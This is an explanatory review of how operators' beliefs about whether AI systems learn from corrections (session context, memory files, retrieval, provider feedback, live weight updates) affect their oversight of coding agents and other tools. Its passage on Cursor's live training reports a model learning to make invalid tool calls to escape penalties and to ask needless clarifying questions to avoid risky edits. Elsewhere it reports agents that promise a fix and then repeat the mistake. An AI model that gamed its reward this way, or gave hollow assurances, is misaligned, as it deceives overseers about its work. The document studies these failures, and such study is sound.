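# How operators' mistaken beliefs about AI learning affect their oversight

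## Operators, mental models and oversight decisions

People who work with AI systems also supervise them by choosing which tasks to delegate, checking some of the output and correcting mistakes. How closely they supervise depends partly on what they believe the system learns along the way. For example, a software developer might use a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs programs on its own. The agent finishes a job but leaves its debug files in the project folder, so the developer tells it to clean up before it stops. The agent deletes the files and writes that it will do so from now on. When it finishes a second job an hour later, the developer has to decide whether to check the folder.

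Coding agents do sometimes repeat mistakes after users correct them. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, examined 32 long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents over about two months and found 142 cases in which they could match a correction from the user with agent behaviour that violated it. One of the corrections, in their paraphrase, begins "You left debug files again." Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MemoSync*, heard a similar complaint when they interviewed 12 developers who regularly use coding agents. One had asked an agent why it ignored an instruction: "it just said sorry, I'll fix it. Then it made the same mistake again."

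Whether to open the folder depends on whether the product carries anything from the correction into the second job. The developer usually has to guess. The people Zhang and colleagues interviewed could only infer what an agent remembered from its conversations and its configuration files. Seven of the 12 had tried asking the agent to recite what it remembered, which tests the agent's account of its memory rather than the memory itself. The agent's thank-you is also weak evidence, because Zhou and colleagues saw agents acknowledge a correction, or repeat the rule in a plan, and then break the rule in the finished work.

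The developer in this story is an *operator*, a person who uses, supervises or is answerable for an AI system in everyday work. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts the system to use and employs its operators, here perhaps a software firm. The *provider* is the company that develops the system and can change it. The provider is best placed to know what the product stores and when it changes, while the operator mostly sees its output.

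### Mental models and folk theories

A *mental model* is a person's internal picture of what a system does and how it works, which the person uses to predict its behaviour. People build these models through use, drawing on prior knowledge and expectations. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* give an example of prior knowledge misleading someone. A file called .gitignore lists the files that the version-control tool Git should leave alone. A programmer may reasonably but wrongly infer that a coding agent cannot read those files either, and so may unintentionally send sensitive data to an outside company.

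A *folk theory* is an informal explanation of how a technology works, shared among its users and often only partly right. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that "folk" describes the style of explanation, not the sophistication of the person who gives it; researchers and policymakers hold folk theories too. A mental model differs in that it belongs to one person and produces that person's predictions, whereas someone can repeat a folk theory without ever acting on it.

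Researchers often use the two terms interchangeably, as Sanchez and colleagues complain. They also measure mental models in very different ways, with interviews, drawings, card sorting, and tests in which people predict what a system will do next. An operator who tells an interviewer that "it learns from us" might still check every output, so a survey answer about AI learning is not a direct measure of oversight.

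Mental models also differ in depth. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) distinguish a *functional* model, which covers how to use a system, from a *structural* one, which covers how and why it works. An operator with a functional model of a coding agent might know that rules written in the project's instruction file usually change what the agent does. An operator with a structural model would know that this happens because the product gives the language model the text of that file each time work begins, and that the language model itself does not change. Both operators would ordinarily make the same predictions, but when a rule typed into yesterday's chat has no effect today, only the operator with the structural model can explain why. Kulesza and colleagues give the example of a computer that fails to power on, which a person cannot fix just by knowing how to use a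 computer.

An operator probably doesn't need a detailed structural model of an AI system. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) describe a novice who thinks that a computer remembers typed text once someone presses "save". That model leaves out nearly everything about computers, but it correctly predicts that switching off without saving will lose the work. Knowing where corrections go might serve an operator just as well. A full structural model is out of reach anyway. In *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, Liao and Vaughan (2023) noted that even experts did not fully understand the mechanism inside large language models. It is much easier to learn where a product stores its notes, since that is ordinary software and the question has a definite answer.

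Operators may well get even this small piece wrong. Liao and Vaughan cite the design researcher Donald Norman's observation that mental models tend to be incomplete and unstable, favour simple rules and have unclear boundaries. The unclear boundaries matter most here, because what an operator calls "the AI" is a language model plus the application around it, and the application can keep notes while the model stays fixed. An operator who doesn't distinguish the two will find it hard to say which of them, if either, has learned anything. Kulesza and colleagues noted in their 2012 paper that mental models are surprisingly hard to change once people have built them, even when people know of contradictory evidence. An operator who sees an agent repeat a mistake a few times may therefore still believe that it learns from its mistakes.

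### The four decisions

Most of an operator's oversight comes down to deciding what to delegate, how much to check, what feedback to give and what to report.

The first oversight decision is what to delegate, and people already have expectations of an AI system before they have used it. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 online workers answered sets of 12 trivia questions and estimated how an AI system or another person would do on the same set. The third of workers who never saw any scores guessed that the AI would get 3.0 more questions right than they had themselves, against 0.8 more for another person. Workers who did see scores adjusted their estimates mostly within the first four to six sets, though they continued to rate the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above people with similar scores. The study measured crowd workers'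 beliefs about trivia ability, not operators' beliefs about learning. It does suggest that regular scores can correct a wrong estimate fairly fast, but few operators get a score after each task.

Ten of the 12 developers in Zhang and colleagues' interviews rarely read the agent's code line by line and inspected it only when results were wrong. By contrast, *SWE-chat* (2026), an analysis of real coding sessions, found that the most common type of user meticulously corrected the agent's output. Both findings can be true, since people can carefully correct the errors they notice without looking for others. The interviews aren't evidence that beliefs about AI learning led developers to skip checks, because those developers mainly wanted to finish the task at hand, which is reason enough to skip them.

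Feedback can mean a sentence in the chat, a click on a rating button, a new line in an instruction file or a message to the provider. These go to different places, and whether a correction lasts depends on where it goes. The developers in the interviews mostly repeated the instruction in their next prompt, without knowing whether the agent would follow it.

An *incident report* is a record of a failure or near miss sent to someone with a duty to investigate it. Feedback goes to the agent instead. It may improve the agent's next answer, but it does not inform the deployer or help other operators who are about to meet the same fault. An operator who thinks the agent has already learned from its error may feel there is nothing left to report, but this is a guess that none of the studies described so far tested.

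### Reliance and automation complacency

*Reliance* means acting on a system's output, whether or not one trusts it. For example, a developer with a deadline may accept code they have doubts about. *Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants. Both ideas are older than language models.

They come largely from aviation. The Flight Safety Foundation (2010) described how most airline pilots went from taking an active part in many processes to supervising the automation as flight-deck automation improved, and warned that this shift could lead to complacency. The word already had a long history in accident reports. In *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, a NASA memorandum, Prinzel (2002) recorded that complacency had been a contributing factor in numerous accidents and incidents. He defined it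 in psychological terms as a self-satisfaction that can lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that the system is in a satisfactory state.

Assumptions are hard to observe, so researchers have since mostly defined complacency by behaviour, as monitoring a system too seldom and missing failures as a result. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" to mean over-reliance that can produce such monitoring failures. They also listed conditions that affect monitoring, including workload and the automation's reliability and consistency. Laboratory work supports both factors. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* found that people in a flight simulation caught far fewer automation failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010)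 found complacency when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention.

People who monitor automated plants spend hours looking for faults that almost never occur, and their attention declines. Human-factors researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement and have observed it in industrial process control, train operation and the detection of computer intrusions.

The word "warrants" in the definition matters because an operator who seldom checks a system that seldom fails is not complacent. Suppose that checking the project folder takes five minutes and always catches the problem, and that a missed problem leads to an hour of extra work later. Checking then saves time on average whenever the chance of a problem is above 5/60, or about 8%.

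Zhou and colleagues' data suggest how large that chance might be. They gave six AI models 19 tasks containing 29 checks on the user's known preferences. The agents satisfied 31.6% of the checks without access to those preferences and 55.0% with the full written list. They therefore failed 45% of the checks even when the preferences had been saved and shown to them. An operator who assumes that the agent has learned from a correction would expect a failure rate near zero and not check the folder. The measured rates come from one user's recurring complaints, so they are probably high and shouldn't be applied to coding agents in general. But the true rate would have to be several times lower for skipping the check to make sense in this example.

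People in the aviation studies became complacent because the automation kept working, whereas the developer becomes complacent just after the AI has failed, because the failure led to a correction and a polite reply.

### Three mistaken beliefs about learning

*Learning on the job* here means lasting improvement in a deployed system that comes from its own work or its operator's corrections. Operators can be wrong about it in three ways.

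**Operators may believe that the system learns when it does not.** Lin describes a folk theory that language models "learn from my chats and remember me", which leads people to trust apparent learning too much. Streaming services adjust their recommendations to what people watch, which can lead people to expect the same of other products, according to *Mental Models*, a chapter of Google PAIR's design guidance. The agent's own behaviour also reinforces the belief. A correction stays in the text that the model reads for the rest of the conversation, so the agent often does improve for an hour or so, and the operator has no obvious cue that the improvement may end with the conversation. An operator who holds this belief would probably delegate more and check less after each correction.

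**Another mistaken belief is that the system cannot learn when it can.** Lin pairs the first folk theory with its opposite, that language models are "stateless and remember nothing". This is partly true because ordinary use does not change the model's internal parameters, but many products store notes and feed them back in later. One developer in Zhang and colleagues' study opened an agent's memory list and found more than a thousand lines.

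Stored notes can change an AI model's behaviour a great deal, sometimes for the worse. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), models without stored notes wrongly claimed to find flaws in at most 4% of sound arguments. With notes that favoured rigour, the rate reached 64.5% for Anthropic's Sonnet-5. An operator who is sure that nothing carries over has no reason to look for lasting changes like this, and may also stop giving corrections that the product would have kept.

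**An operator may believe that the system is unchanged when the provider has updated it.** Liao and Vaughan observed that a language model's responses can change with updates whose details providers often do not make clear, and that a change to any component can alter how the whole application behaves. In its review of teamwork research, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) lists telling teammates about changes they may have missed among the things that keep human teams coordinated. When a provider updates a product without notice, the operator keeps supervising it as if it were the old version. The operator may then waste effort guarding against a fault that the update fixed, or miss an error because the update broke something that the operator stopped checking months ago.

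Whether any of these beliefs is mistaken depends on the product and its settings. The belief that an agent learns from corrections, for example, may be roughly true when the agent's memory is on and false when it is off. Lin advises asking where the particular product stores information and how it reuses that information. The beliefs can also reinforce one another. If an operator corrects an agent on Monday, the provider ships an update on Tuesday, and the error is gone on Wednesday, an operator who doesn't know about the update will reasonably credit the correction and expect the next one to work too.

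## What a deployed system keeps from a correction

When the developer tells the coding agent to delete its debug files, the instruction becomes part of the current conversation. It may also end up in a notes file, in a document collection the agent can search, or in the provider's training data. At least one company trains its model on users' reactions and can release a new version within hours. Default settings the developer has never looked at often determine where the instruction goes.

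| Where the correction goes | What the product stores | Who benefits | How soon | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current session | The text of the conversation | The operator | At once | The session ends, or the product condenses a long conversation and drops the instruction |
| Persistent memory | A note or rule in a file or account | The operator, or a team that shares the file | Next session, sometimes later | Nobody writes the note, the note is too narrow, or the model does not follow it |
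| Searchable documents | A guide, a log or a past conversation | Everyone whose system searches the store | The next request that finds the document | The system does not open the right document |
| Feedback to the provider | A rating, sometimes with the whole conversation | Possibly all users | Months, if ever | The provider does not use it, or the update changes something else |
| Weight updates from live use | New model parameters | All users of the model | Hours to days | One correction counts for almost nothing, or the model learns to game the signal |

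### The current session

A *session* is one continuous conversation or run with an AI system. The model can read the session's content while it lasts, so corrections tend to work straight away.

Corrections don't always work, even within a session. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions, including those in SWE-chat, and used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. In 38% of the episodes, the agent had broken an explicit constraint. The study attributed 36% of episodes to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received, and only 4.3% to lost context, where the agent failed to carry forward an earlier constraint or decision, for instance by deleting something the developer had asked it to keep.

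Agents therefore seem to break rules they still have access to far more often than they lose access to them. This split is rough because the language model that labelled the causes agreed with human experts 72% of the time and could not determine a cause for 27% of episodes. The shares cover only episodes in which someone objected, so they don't measure how often agents break rules overall. The rate of such episodes fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken constraints made up a growing share of them.

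An operator can also lose a correction within a single long session. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so products condense older parts of a conversation when it grows too long. Anthropic warns users of Claude Code, its coding agent, that instructions given only in the chat can disappear at that point.

### Persistent memory

*Persistent memory* is stored text, such as notes or instruction files, that the product feeds to the model again in later sessions. A correction stored this way helps users of the account or project that holds it. It does not correct the model's answers to other users, as Riemer and Peter point out in *AI doesn’t really ‘learn’* (2025).

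Products differ in who writes the notes and when. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code starts each session fresh, then loads instruction files called CLAUDE.md, which operators write, and notes called auto memory, which the agent writes based on operators' corrections and preferences. Auto memory was on by default in mid-2026, but the agent does not save notes in every session. At the start of a session, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main notes file, and the agent has to open any further notes itself.

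The note's location also determines which agents can use it. Auto memory stays on one machine, so a rule saved there about debug files won't reach a colleague's agent, or the developer's own agent on another computer. A rule in the project's CLAUDE.md file reaches the whole team if they share the file through version control. Anthropic suggests adding a rule to that file when the agent makes the same mistake a second time.

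Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had its memory feature off by default in May 2026. Once an operator turns it on, Codex writes notes in the background after a conversation has been idle for a while, and it skips short sessions, according to OpenAI's *Memories*. So a developer who corrects the agent may see no effect in a new conversation a minute later, and then see one the next day. OpenAI tells teams to keep rules that must always apply in an instruction file called AGENTS.md or in other project documentation, rather than relying on memories alone.

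ChatGPT's memory has moved furthest from a plain list of notes. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the original 2024 version saved details mainly when the user gave a strong cue such as "remember", and those details went stale. Since 2025 a background process has also drawn on past chats. OpenAI's June 2026 version revises its notes as time passes, so a note about a planned trip becomes a note about a past one. This should help with stale notes, but it also means that the stored version of a correction can change after the operator gives it. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but the summary is incomplete and changes can take time to spread, according to OpenAI's October 2026 help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*.

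With memory on, "it learns from my corrections" is true only in the sense that the product sometimes saves a correction and the model reads it next time. The model may still not follow it, as Zhou and colleagues found with agents that had the user's full list of preferences. For anything that must happen every time, Anthropic recommends a hook, a command that the product runs automatically at a fixed point. The developer could write a hook that deletes debug files at the end of each job, so it would matter little what the agent remembers.

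### Fixing the same vulnerability twice

In Tang and colleagues' logs, when a developer objected to something in one session, the next session in the same project also contained an objection 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one. We would expect this gap if agents don't learn from corrections, but also if some projects are harder than others or some developers complain more.

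*PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, November 2026) reports a controlled experiment on this question. The experiment used security errors, which suit the purpose because code can pass its ordinary tests and still contain a vulnerability. The researchers built 14 sequences of short Python tasks. Each sequence started with a task on which three coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code) had all written working but insecure code. Each agent saw which security tests its code had failed, but not the name of the weakness, and tried to repair the code. The agents succeeded in 36 of 42 cases (85.7%).

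The agents then did zero, three or six unrelated tasks, and then two new tasks where the same class of vulnerability could occur. One was a variant of the task they had fixed, and the other was a different problem. The researchers ran each new task five times and compared the results with those of agents that had never seen the first task.

When the later tasks came in a new session, the agents reintroduced the same class of vulnerability in 26.7% of runs. Agents with no earlier fix introduced it in 27.5%, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The rates were similar because no agent had saved anything about the fix, even though the researchers had switched the memory features on.

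The experiment also included later tasks in the same session as the fix, and new sessions for which the agent had written itself a note at the researchers' request. The table gives the share of runs with the vulnerability when the later task came straight after the fix.

| Condition | Variant of the fixed task | Different problem, same class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No earlier fix | 36.7% | 18.3% |
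| New session | 35.6% | 21.7% |
| Same session | 13.9% | 20.0% |
| New session with the agent's own note | 13.9% | 13.9% |

While the fix was still in the conversation, the agents were much less likely to repeat the error on a variant of the task. After six unrelated tasks, they still repeated it only 15.4% of the time. They could therefore write the secure version. But the fix did not help them with a different problem, even in the same session.

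The notes did as well as the conversation on variants. On different problems the rate was a few points lower than with no earlier fix, but the difference could easily be chance. (One of the new-session results without a note, a drop of 6.1 points on variants after six unrelated tasks, did pass the test of statistical significance. Since none of the later sessions held any trace of the fix, I would put it down to luck.)

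The notes probably helped so little elsewhere because they were too specific. Of the 36 requests for a note, 28 produced one, and 13 of those notes tied the lesson to the functions or data fields of the task the agent had just fixed. For example, a note about capping the number of entries in a profile cache is useful if the next task has a profile cache, but it is easy to overlook if the next task has an upload queue, even though an attacker could fill up either one. A raw record of the error was no better. In a preliminary study of 135 fixes, pasting the failed code and its repair into the next session recovered only a third to two-thirds of the same-session benefit on variants.

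General advice failed for the opposite reason. Guo and colleagues gave agents a published list of 218 secure-coding principles, with entries as broad as "Validate data length", and the vulnerability still appeared in 24.2% of runs. Picking out only the relevant principles by hand brought the rate to 23.3%, which was not a measurable improvement either. The rate fell to 16.7% when they rewrote the relevant principle for a particular kind of code, for example by telling the agent to limit the number and size of entries whenever it adds a caller's data to a long-lived store.

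If the same holds for everyday corrections, the developer should avoid both "remove debug_test.py" and "keep things tidy". A rule such as "before reporting a job as finished, delete any temporary files you created" specifies a recurring situation and what to do in it.

The researchers then built a system, also called PRECEPT, that automates this rewriting and keeps a revision only if it helps in new test runs. The system cut recurrence in new sessions to 11.5%. But each agent's set of principles took at least 35,600 runs to develop, so this is still far from an agent that improves because someone corrected it.

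All three agents ran on the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so the experiment compared the software around the model more than it compared different AI systems. Codex and Claude Code normally run on their providers' own models, which might save more notes or write better ones. Each agent needed something to fix, so the researchers chose starting tasks that all three had failed. The 26.7% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often coding agents write insecure code. The corrections were failing tests on single Python functions, and a sentence from an operator might work better or worse.

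### Searchable documents

A deployer can also put corrections in documents that the system searches at each request, such as a style guide or a log of past mistakes. The model reads only the parts that the search returns, so the documents together can be much longer than a memory file. One correction can help everyone whose system searches the same documents, and it takes effect the next time a search returns it.

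The search is the weak point, because an agent that never opens the right document will behave as if nobody had written it. Guo and colleagues encountered this problem when they moved from single functions to 48 tasks from real software projects. Their agent received an index and opened the documents it judged relevant. About 13% of its working code was secure, with or without the documents.

The researchers then examined 30 tasks on which the agent had left working but insecure code. The agent opened no documents on 10 of them. On 16 of the other 20, it never returned to a document after its first edit, although tasks of this kind typically involved about a hundred actions. About half of the 30 tasks also required knowledge of how the particular project handles security, so better search would not have solved everything.

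A stored lesson can also do harm when an agent applies it where it doesn't fit. One principle in Codex's library came from tasks about leaking sensitive information and gave instructions for filling in text templates. Codex then applied it to templates that used a different notation and garbled them. Runs that opened this principle failed their ordinary tests 72% of the time, compared with 33% for other runs on the same class of task.

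A bad correction can also be hard to withdraw, because copies of it may be stored in several places. In ChatGPT, for example, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it. An operator may have to remove the memory, the chat and any files that repeat the mistake.

### Feedback to the provider

Corrections typed at work usually do not become training data. OpenAI does not train on inputs or outputs from its business products by default, although organisations can choose to share them. Anthropic has a similar rule for commercial customers, except for material they report with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. After such a click, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user and customer before using the feedback.

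A developer on a company account could therefore correct an agent a hundred times in the chat without giving the provider anything to train on, while a single click on a feedback button might. On a personal ChatGPT account, OpenAI may train on the chats themselves if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. In all these cases the company only reserves the right to use the material, so the operator can't tell whether a particular complaint made any difference.

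A mammography application in Moscow gives an idea of how slow this route is when a provider does act on feedback. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues (2025) followed the Celsus system, which marks possible signs of breast cancer, at 112 medical facilities from March 2021 to the end of 2022. Radiologists could click to agree or disagree with its output, and the testing team forwarded their answers to the provider. In total, 33 radiologists gave 8,406 answers and disagreed in 20.8%.

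Clicking "disagree" did not change how the system handled the next patient. The provider released major updates in months 9 and 15 of the monitoring period, and each version went through a new accuracy test. A radiologist who clicked "disagree" in the first month therefore waited about eight months for the next major version, and that version might not fix the error.

The system did get better, as measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen mammogram with pathology above one without. The AUC was 0.73 in the first test and 0.81 just before clinical use. It reached 0.91 after the month-9 update and 0.94 after the month-15 update. The version that entered Moscow's compulsory health insurance system in January 2023 scored 0.91. With only 100 mammograms in the test set, the differences among the last three scores mean little.

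It is hard to say how much the clicks contributed. The rise from 0.73 to 0.81 came before radiologists were using the system in practice. The later updates also drew on more training data, changes to the neural network and monthly reports from the testers. Each click gave the provider very little information, since it did not show what was wrong. The month-9 update added a category of finding that radiologists must have requested some other way, because a click could only record agreement or disagreement.

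Updates can also make some things worse. After month 15, the system caught more disease, with sensitivity up from 0.84 to 0.92, but specificity fell from 0.86 to 0.78, which meant about four more false alarms among the 50 test mammograms without pathology.

### Weight updates from live use

A *weight update* changes a model's numerical parameters through training. In medicine, deployers normally freeze those parameters when they put a model to use, and Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, found few examples of later updates. Riemer and Peter likewise wrote in 2025 that systems such as ChatGPT do not learn after development. This is still a good default assumption, but it is not true of every product.

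Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer model on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions into reward signals, and uses those signals to adjust the model's weights. It releases the new version if it passes tests for regressions. In a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor had earlier used a similar method on Tab, its code-completion model. The new version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

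An operator who says of Composer that "it learns from us" is right if "us" means all of its users. The signal is noisy, and Jackson and colleagues need large batches of data to see any progress. The developer's complaint about debug files is one reaction among a huge number. The next version will probably leave fewer debug files only if many other users object to them too, and that change will then apply to everyone, including those who never complained. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would tie the learning more closely to the people who give the corrections.

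Live training can also teach a model the wrong thing. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the training, but an operator could easily have mistaken the extra questions for a sign that the agent was learning to be careful.

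Rosenthal and colleagues want hospitals to adopt adaptive systems too, under a proposal they call dynamic deployment. A system would keep changing in response to signals such as readmission rates, the time doctors spend on each note and expert reviews of its output, while the hospital monitored the results continuously, much as in a clinical trial. The changes could include weight updates, but staff could also rewrite the system's standing instructions, switch to another model or train the users, so the system could improve without any change to a model's weights.

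The proposed design faces practical obstacles. Many leading models are proprietary, and hospitals that use them through a vendor often can't change the weights. Rules on pre-approved changes might ease the regulatory obstacles. Rosenthal and colleagues also accept that continual learning won't suit every use. They expect less benefit for predictable tasks such as image-based diagnosis, and they think the risks may outweigh the benefits in surgical robotics or in systems that run without human oversight. By that reasoning, mammography may be better served by the slower process, in which the provider retests each major version, than by a model that changes every time a radiologist disagrees.

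## What operators believe about AI learning

Operators can't see most of the routes a correction can take, so they have to guess what happens to it. Researchers have recorded some of these guesses, but mostly from ordinary chatbot users, and usually in studies of other topics, such as privacy or accessibility. There is much less evidence about people who oversee an AI system as part of their job.

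### Memory mistaken for training

*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 Chinese chatbot users aged 19 to 27, with ChatGPT's memory feature as the main example. (In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up stored text and adds it to what the model reads.) The researchers recruited people through online questionnaires, and the interviewees' fields ranged from naval architecture to design.

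ChatGPT's memory does not change the model's parameters, although OpenAI may separately train on some personal chats. Two interviewees suspected that memory was a form of further training. One wondered whether ChatGPT gathered new information from its users and then trained on it. The other asked whether the company relabelled past chats and put them into the model. If memory worked like that, a user's correction would change the model itself, and other users might eventually benefit.

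Other interviewees made the opposite mistake and thought ChatGPT remembered things only within a single conversation. People with this view may start a new chat to "reset" the system when it gets stuck on a flawed instruction. This often works, but if the product has saved the instruction in its notes, the new chat can begin with the same problem.

A few answers were nearly correct. An interviewee with a software engineering background described a system that extracts the points worth remembering and stores them separately, which is roughly what ChatGPT does. But technical experience didn't guarantee a good answer. An AI researcher in the group had never used the memory feature, and several others said they didn't know how it worked.

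The taxonomy in Lin's *Six misconceptions*, a conceptual paper with no data of its own, helps to sort these answers. The misconceptions are that language models are just autocomplete, that they produce the average of the internet, that they only memorise their training data, that they remember everything or nothing about a user, that fine-tuning is a removable filter on a neutral core, and that models think like humans or understand nothing at all. Lin argues that each contains some truth but blurs a distinction.

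People confuse three kinds of memory: the model's weights (*parametric* memory), the text the model is currently reading (*contextual* memory) and the text the product stores outside the model (*external* memory). The interviewees who thought of memory as further training placed external memory in the weights, and those who thought it ended with the chat placed it in the context. Both groups overlooked the external layer, where a correction made at work is most likely to survive, if it survives at all.

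We can't tell from the interviews how common either mistake is. Zhang, Ma and colleagues did not count how many people held each view, and 18 interviews would be too few for a reliable percentage anyway. The two people who mentioned training were guessing in answer to an interviewer's question, and might never have thought about it before. The one who asked about relabelled chats was worried about privacy, and neither mentioned checking ChatGPT's answers less.

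### Corrections typed into the chat

In *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, Adnin and Das (2024) recorded something closer to a belief about corrections. For this study of accessibility, they interviewed 19 blind people who used tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini, between January and March 2024. Nearly all were in the United States, and they included a musician, a small business owner and several people who test or teach assistive technology.

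Three interviewees had asked a chatbot for information related to blindness and received an expression of pity, such as "I'm sorry, you're blind." Interviewees tried to correct such replies by explaining in the chat why they were inappropriate. A clinical psychologist identified in the study as Carla, who used ChatGPT about once a week, did so "in the hopes that that would be incorporated in the future."

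Adnin and Das conclude that these users believed the tools would reuse stored conversations to improve. But Carla's own words express only a hope. Someone can type a correction because it might help and takes little effort, much as people fill in a customer survey, without expecting the next answer to be different. An operator who merely hopes a correction will last has no reason to stop checking.

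ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons had no labels that a screen reader could read out, so many blind users did not know what they were for. This is partly why the interviewees typed their corrections. Earlier research had found that sighted users understood the buttons as a way to give ChatGPT feedback on quality. The missing labels thus led the two groups to different beliefs about how to teach the same product. On a business account today, usually only a click on these buttons, and not a typed correction, could reach the provider's training data.

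Some interviewees also thought that the tools learned from all their users. "It will learn from what other people put in, I think," said one, who imagined that ChatGPT might draw on an email it had written for somebody else. In this theory, users' conversations add to the sources the tool consults, such as a large database. The theory is wrong about the mechanism but internally consistent. If a chatbot looks up its answers, a correction is a new entry, and the next person to ask should get the corrected version.

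### The database theory

Many Americans believe that chatbots look up their answers. The Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 US adults in August 2025, and *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reanalysed the published data. Asked what an AI system does when it answers a question, 45% chose "looking up the exact answer in a database". Only 28% chose the correct option, that it guesses which words should come next based on patterns it has learned. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person writes each answer.

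The poll also asked how AI systems learned to write. Of the respondents, 39% correctly said the systems had read huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written down rules and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions.

Neither question was about whether a system keeps learning while people use it, so any link to corrections is an inference. Believing that a chatbot uses a database could also make people either more or less likely to expect corrections to work. Some of the blind users expected a correction to go straight into the database. But another blind user who believed in a database said she didn't know "who's adding or removing" its contents, and someone who assumes that only the company can edit it would see little point in correcting the chatbot. Someone who thinks that programmers wrote the rules may likewise conclude that the system can't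 learn from an error at all, a belief that also matters for delegation. The 45% is therefore not an estimate of how many people expect their corrections to have a lasting effect.

Using AI often doesn't seem to help people understand it much. Regular users in the Searchlight poll were no better than the public at saying how a chatbot produces an answer (27% chose the right option), although frequent users did better on how AI learned to write. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 US adults from July and early August 2026, in which 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works. When asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right on average and the whole sample got 48%, about what they would have scored by guessing.

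An operator who has used an AI system every day for a year may therefore be more confident than a newcomer but no more knowledgeable. But the Rutgers quiz tested general knowledge about AI, and someone could fail it and still know that the system no longer has yesterday's instructions.

People may also underestimate how much AI companies do with their conversations. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, 43% of respondents knew none of six basic facts about how AI companies store, review or disclose chats. PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* adds that 53% did not know or were not sure that companies train AI on their conversations. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy, so it has an interest in such results. The training question is also a poor test of knowledge for people at work, because the right answer depends on the account, and an employee on a business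 account who answered "not sure" may have understood the situation better than one who was certain.

### What chat logs can show

*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) examined what people typed to a chatbot, rather than asking them what they thought, as polls and interviews do. It used WildChat, a public collection of conversations between anonymous users and a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot could not browse the web, run code or produce images, and since it had no user accounts, it remembered nothing from earlier conversations. Because these limits are documented, the researchers could be sure that when someone asked for one of these things, the chatbot couldn't do it.

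The researchers started with 11,429 English-language conversations that contained Python code. AI models flagged possible cases, and at least one researcher read every conversation that remained after this screening. They found 450 conversations with at least one request that presupposed an ability the chatbot lacked. A few contained more than one kind of such request, so the counts below add up to slightly more than 450.

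| What the user seemed to expect | Conversations |
| --- | --- |
| Reading web pages or other online material | 221 |
| Working out sums or equations like a calculator | 85 |
| Running code | 84 |
| Producing images, audio or other non-text output | 62 |
| Remembering an earlier conversation | 8 |
| Acting on the user's own computer | 7 |
| Knowing about software released after the model's training | 6 |
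| Obeying a command to clear the conversation | 5 |

Only eight conversations concerned memory across sessions. In one, a user wanted to finish some code that "you and i were working on earlier", pasted in a script, and grew frustrated when the chatbot treated it as new. In another, the user had forgotten a system message (a standing instruction to the chatbot) from an earlier conversation and asked for a reminder.

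O'Brien and colleagues' "continuous training" category contains six conversations. It covers requests that treat the model as if it had kept up with software releases since its training, such as moving a program to the "latest" version of a code library. Despite its name, neither this category nor any of the other seven covers the expectation that a chatbot will learn from being corrected.

Such beliefs may be more common than these small numbers suggest, because a belief shows up in a chat log only if it makes someone type something they otherwise wouldn't have. For example, a user who tells a chatbot to stop using an outdated library, and believes it has now learned this, won't mention the library in the next conversation. The log will look the same as that of a user who forgot about the library or didn't care. Believing that an AI system learns from corrections mostly leads people to say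 less and check less, which can't be seen in a log of their messages.

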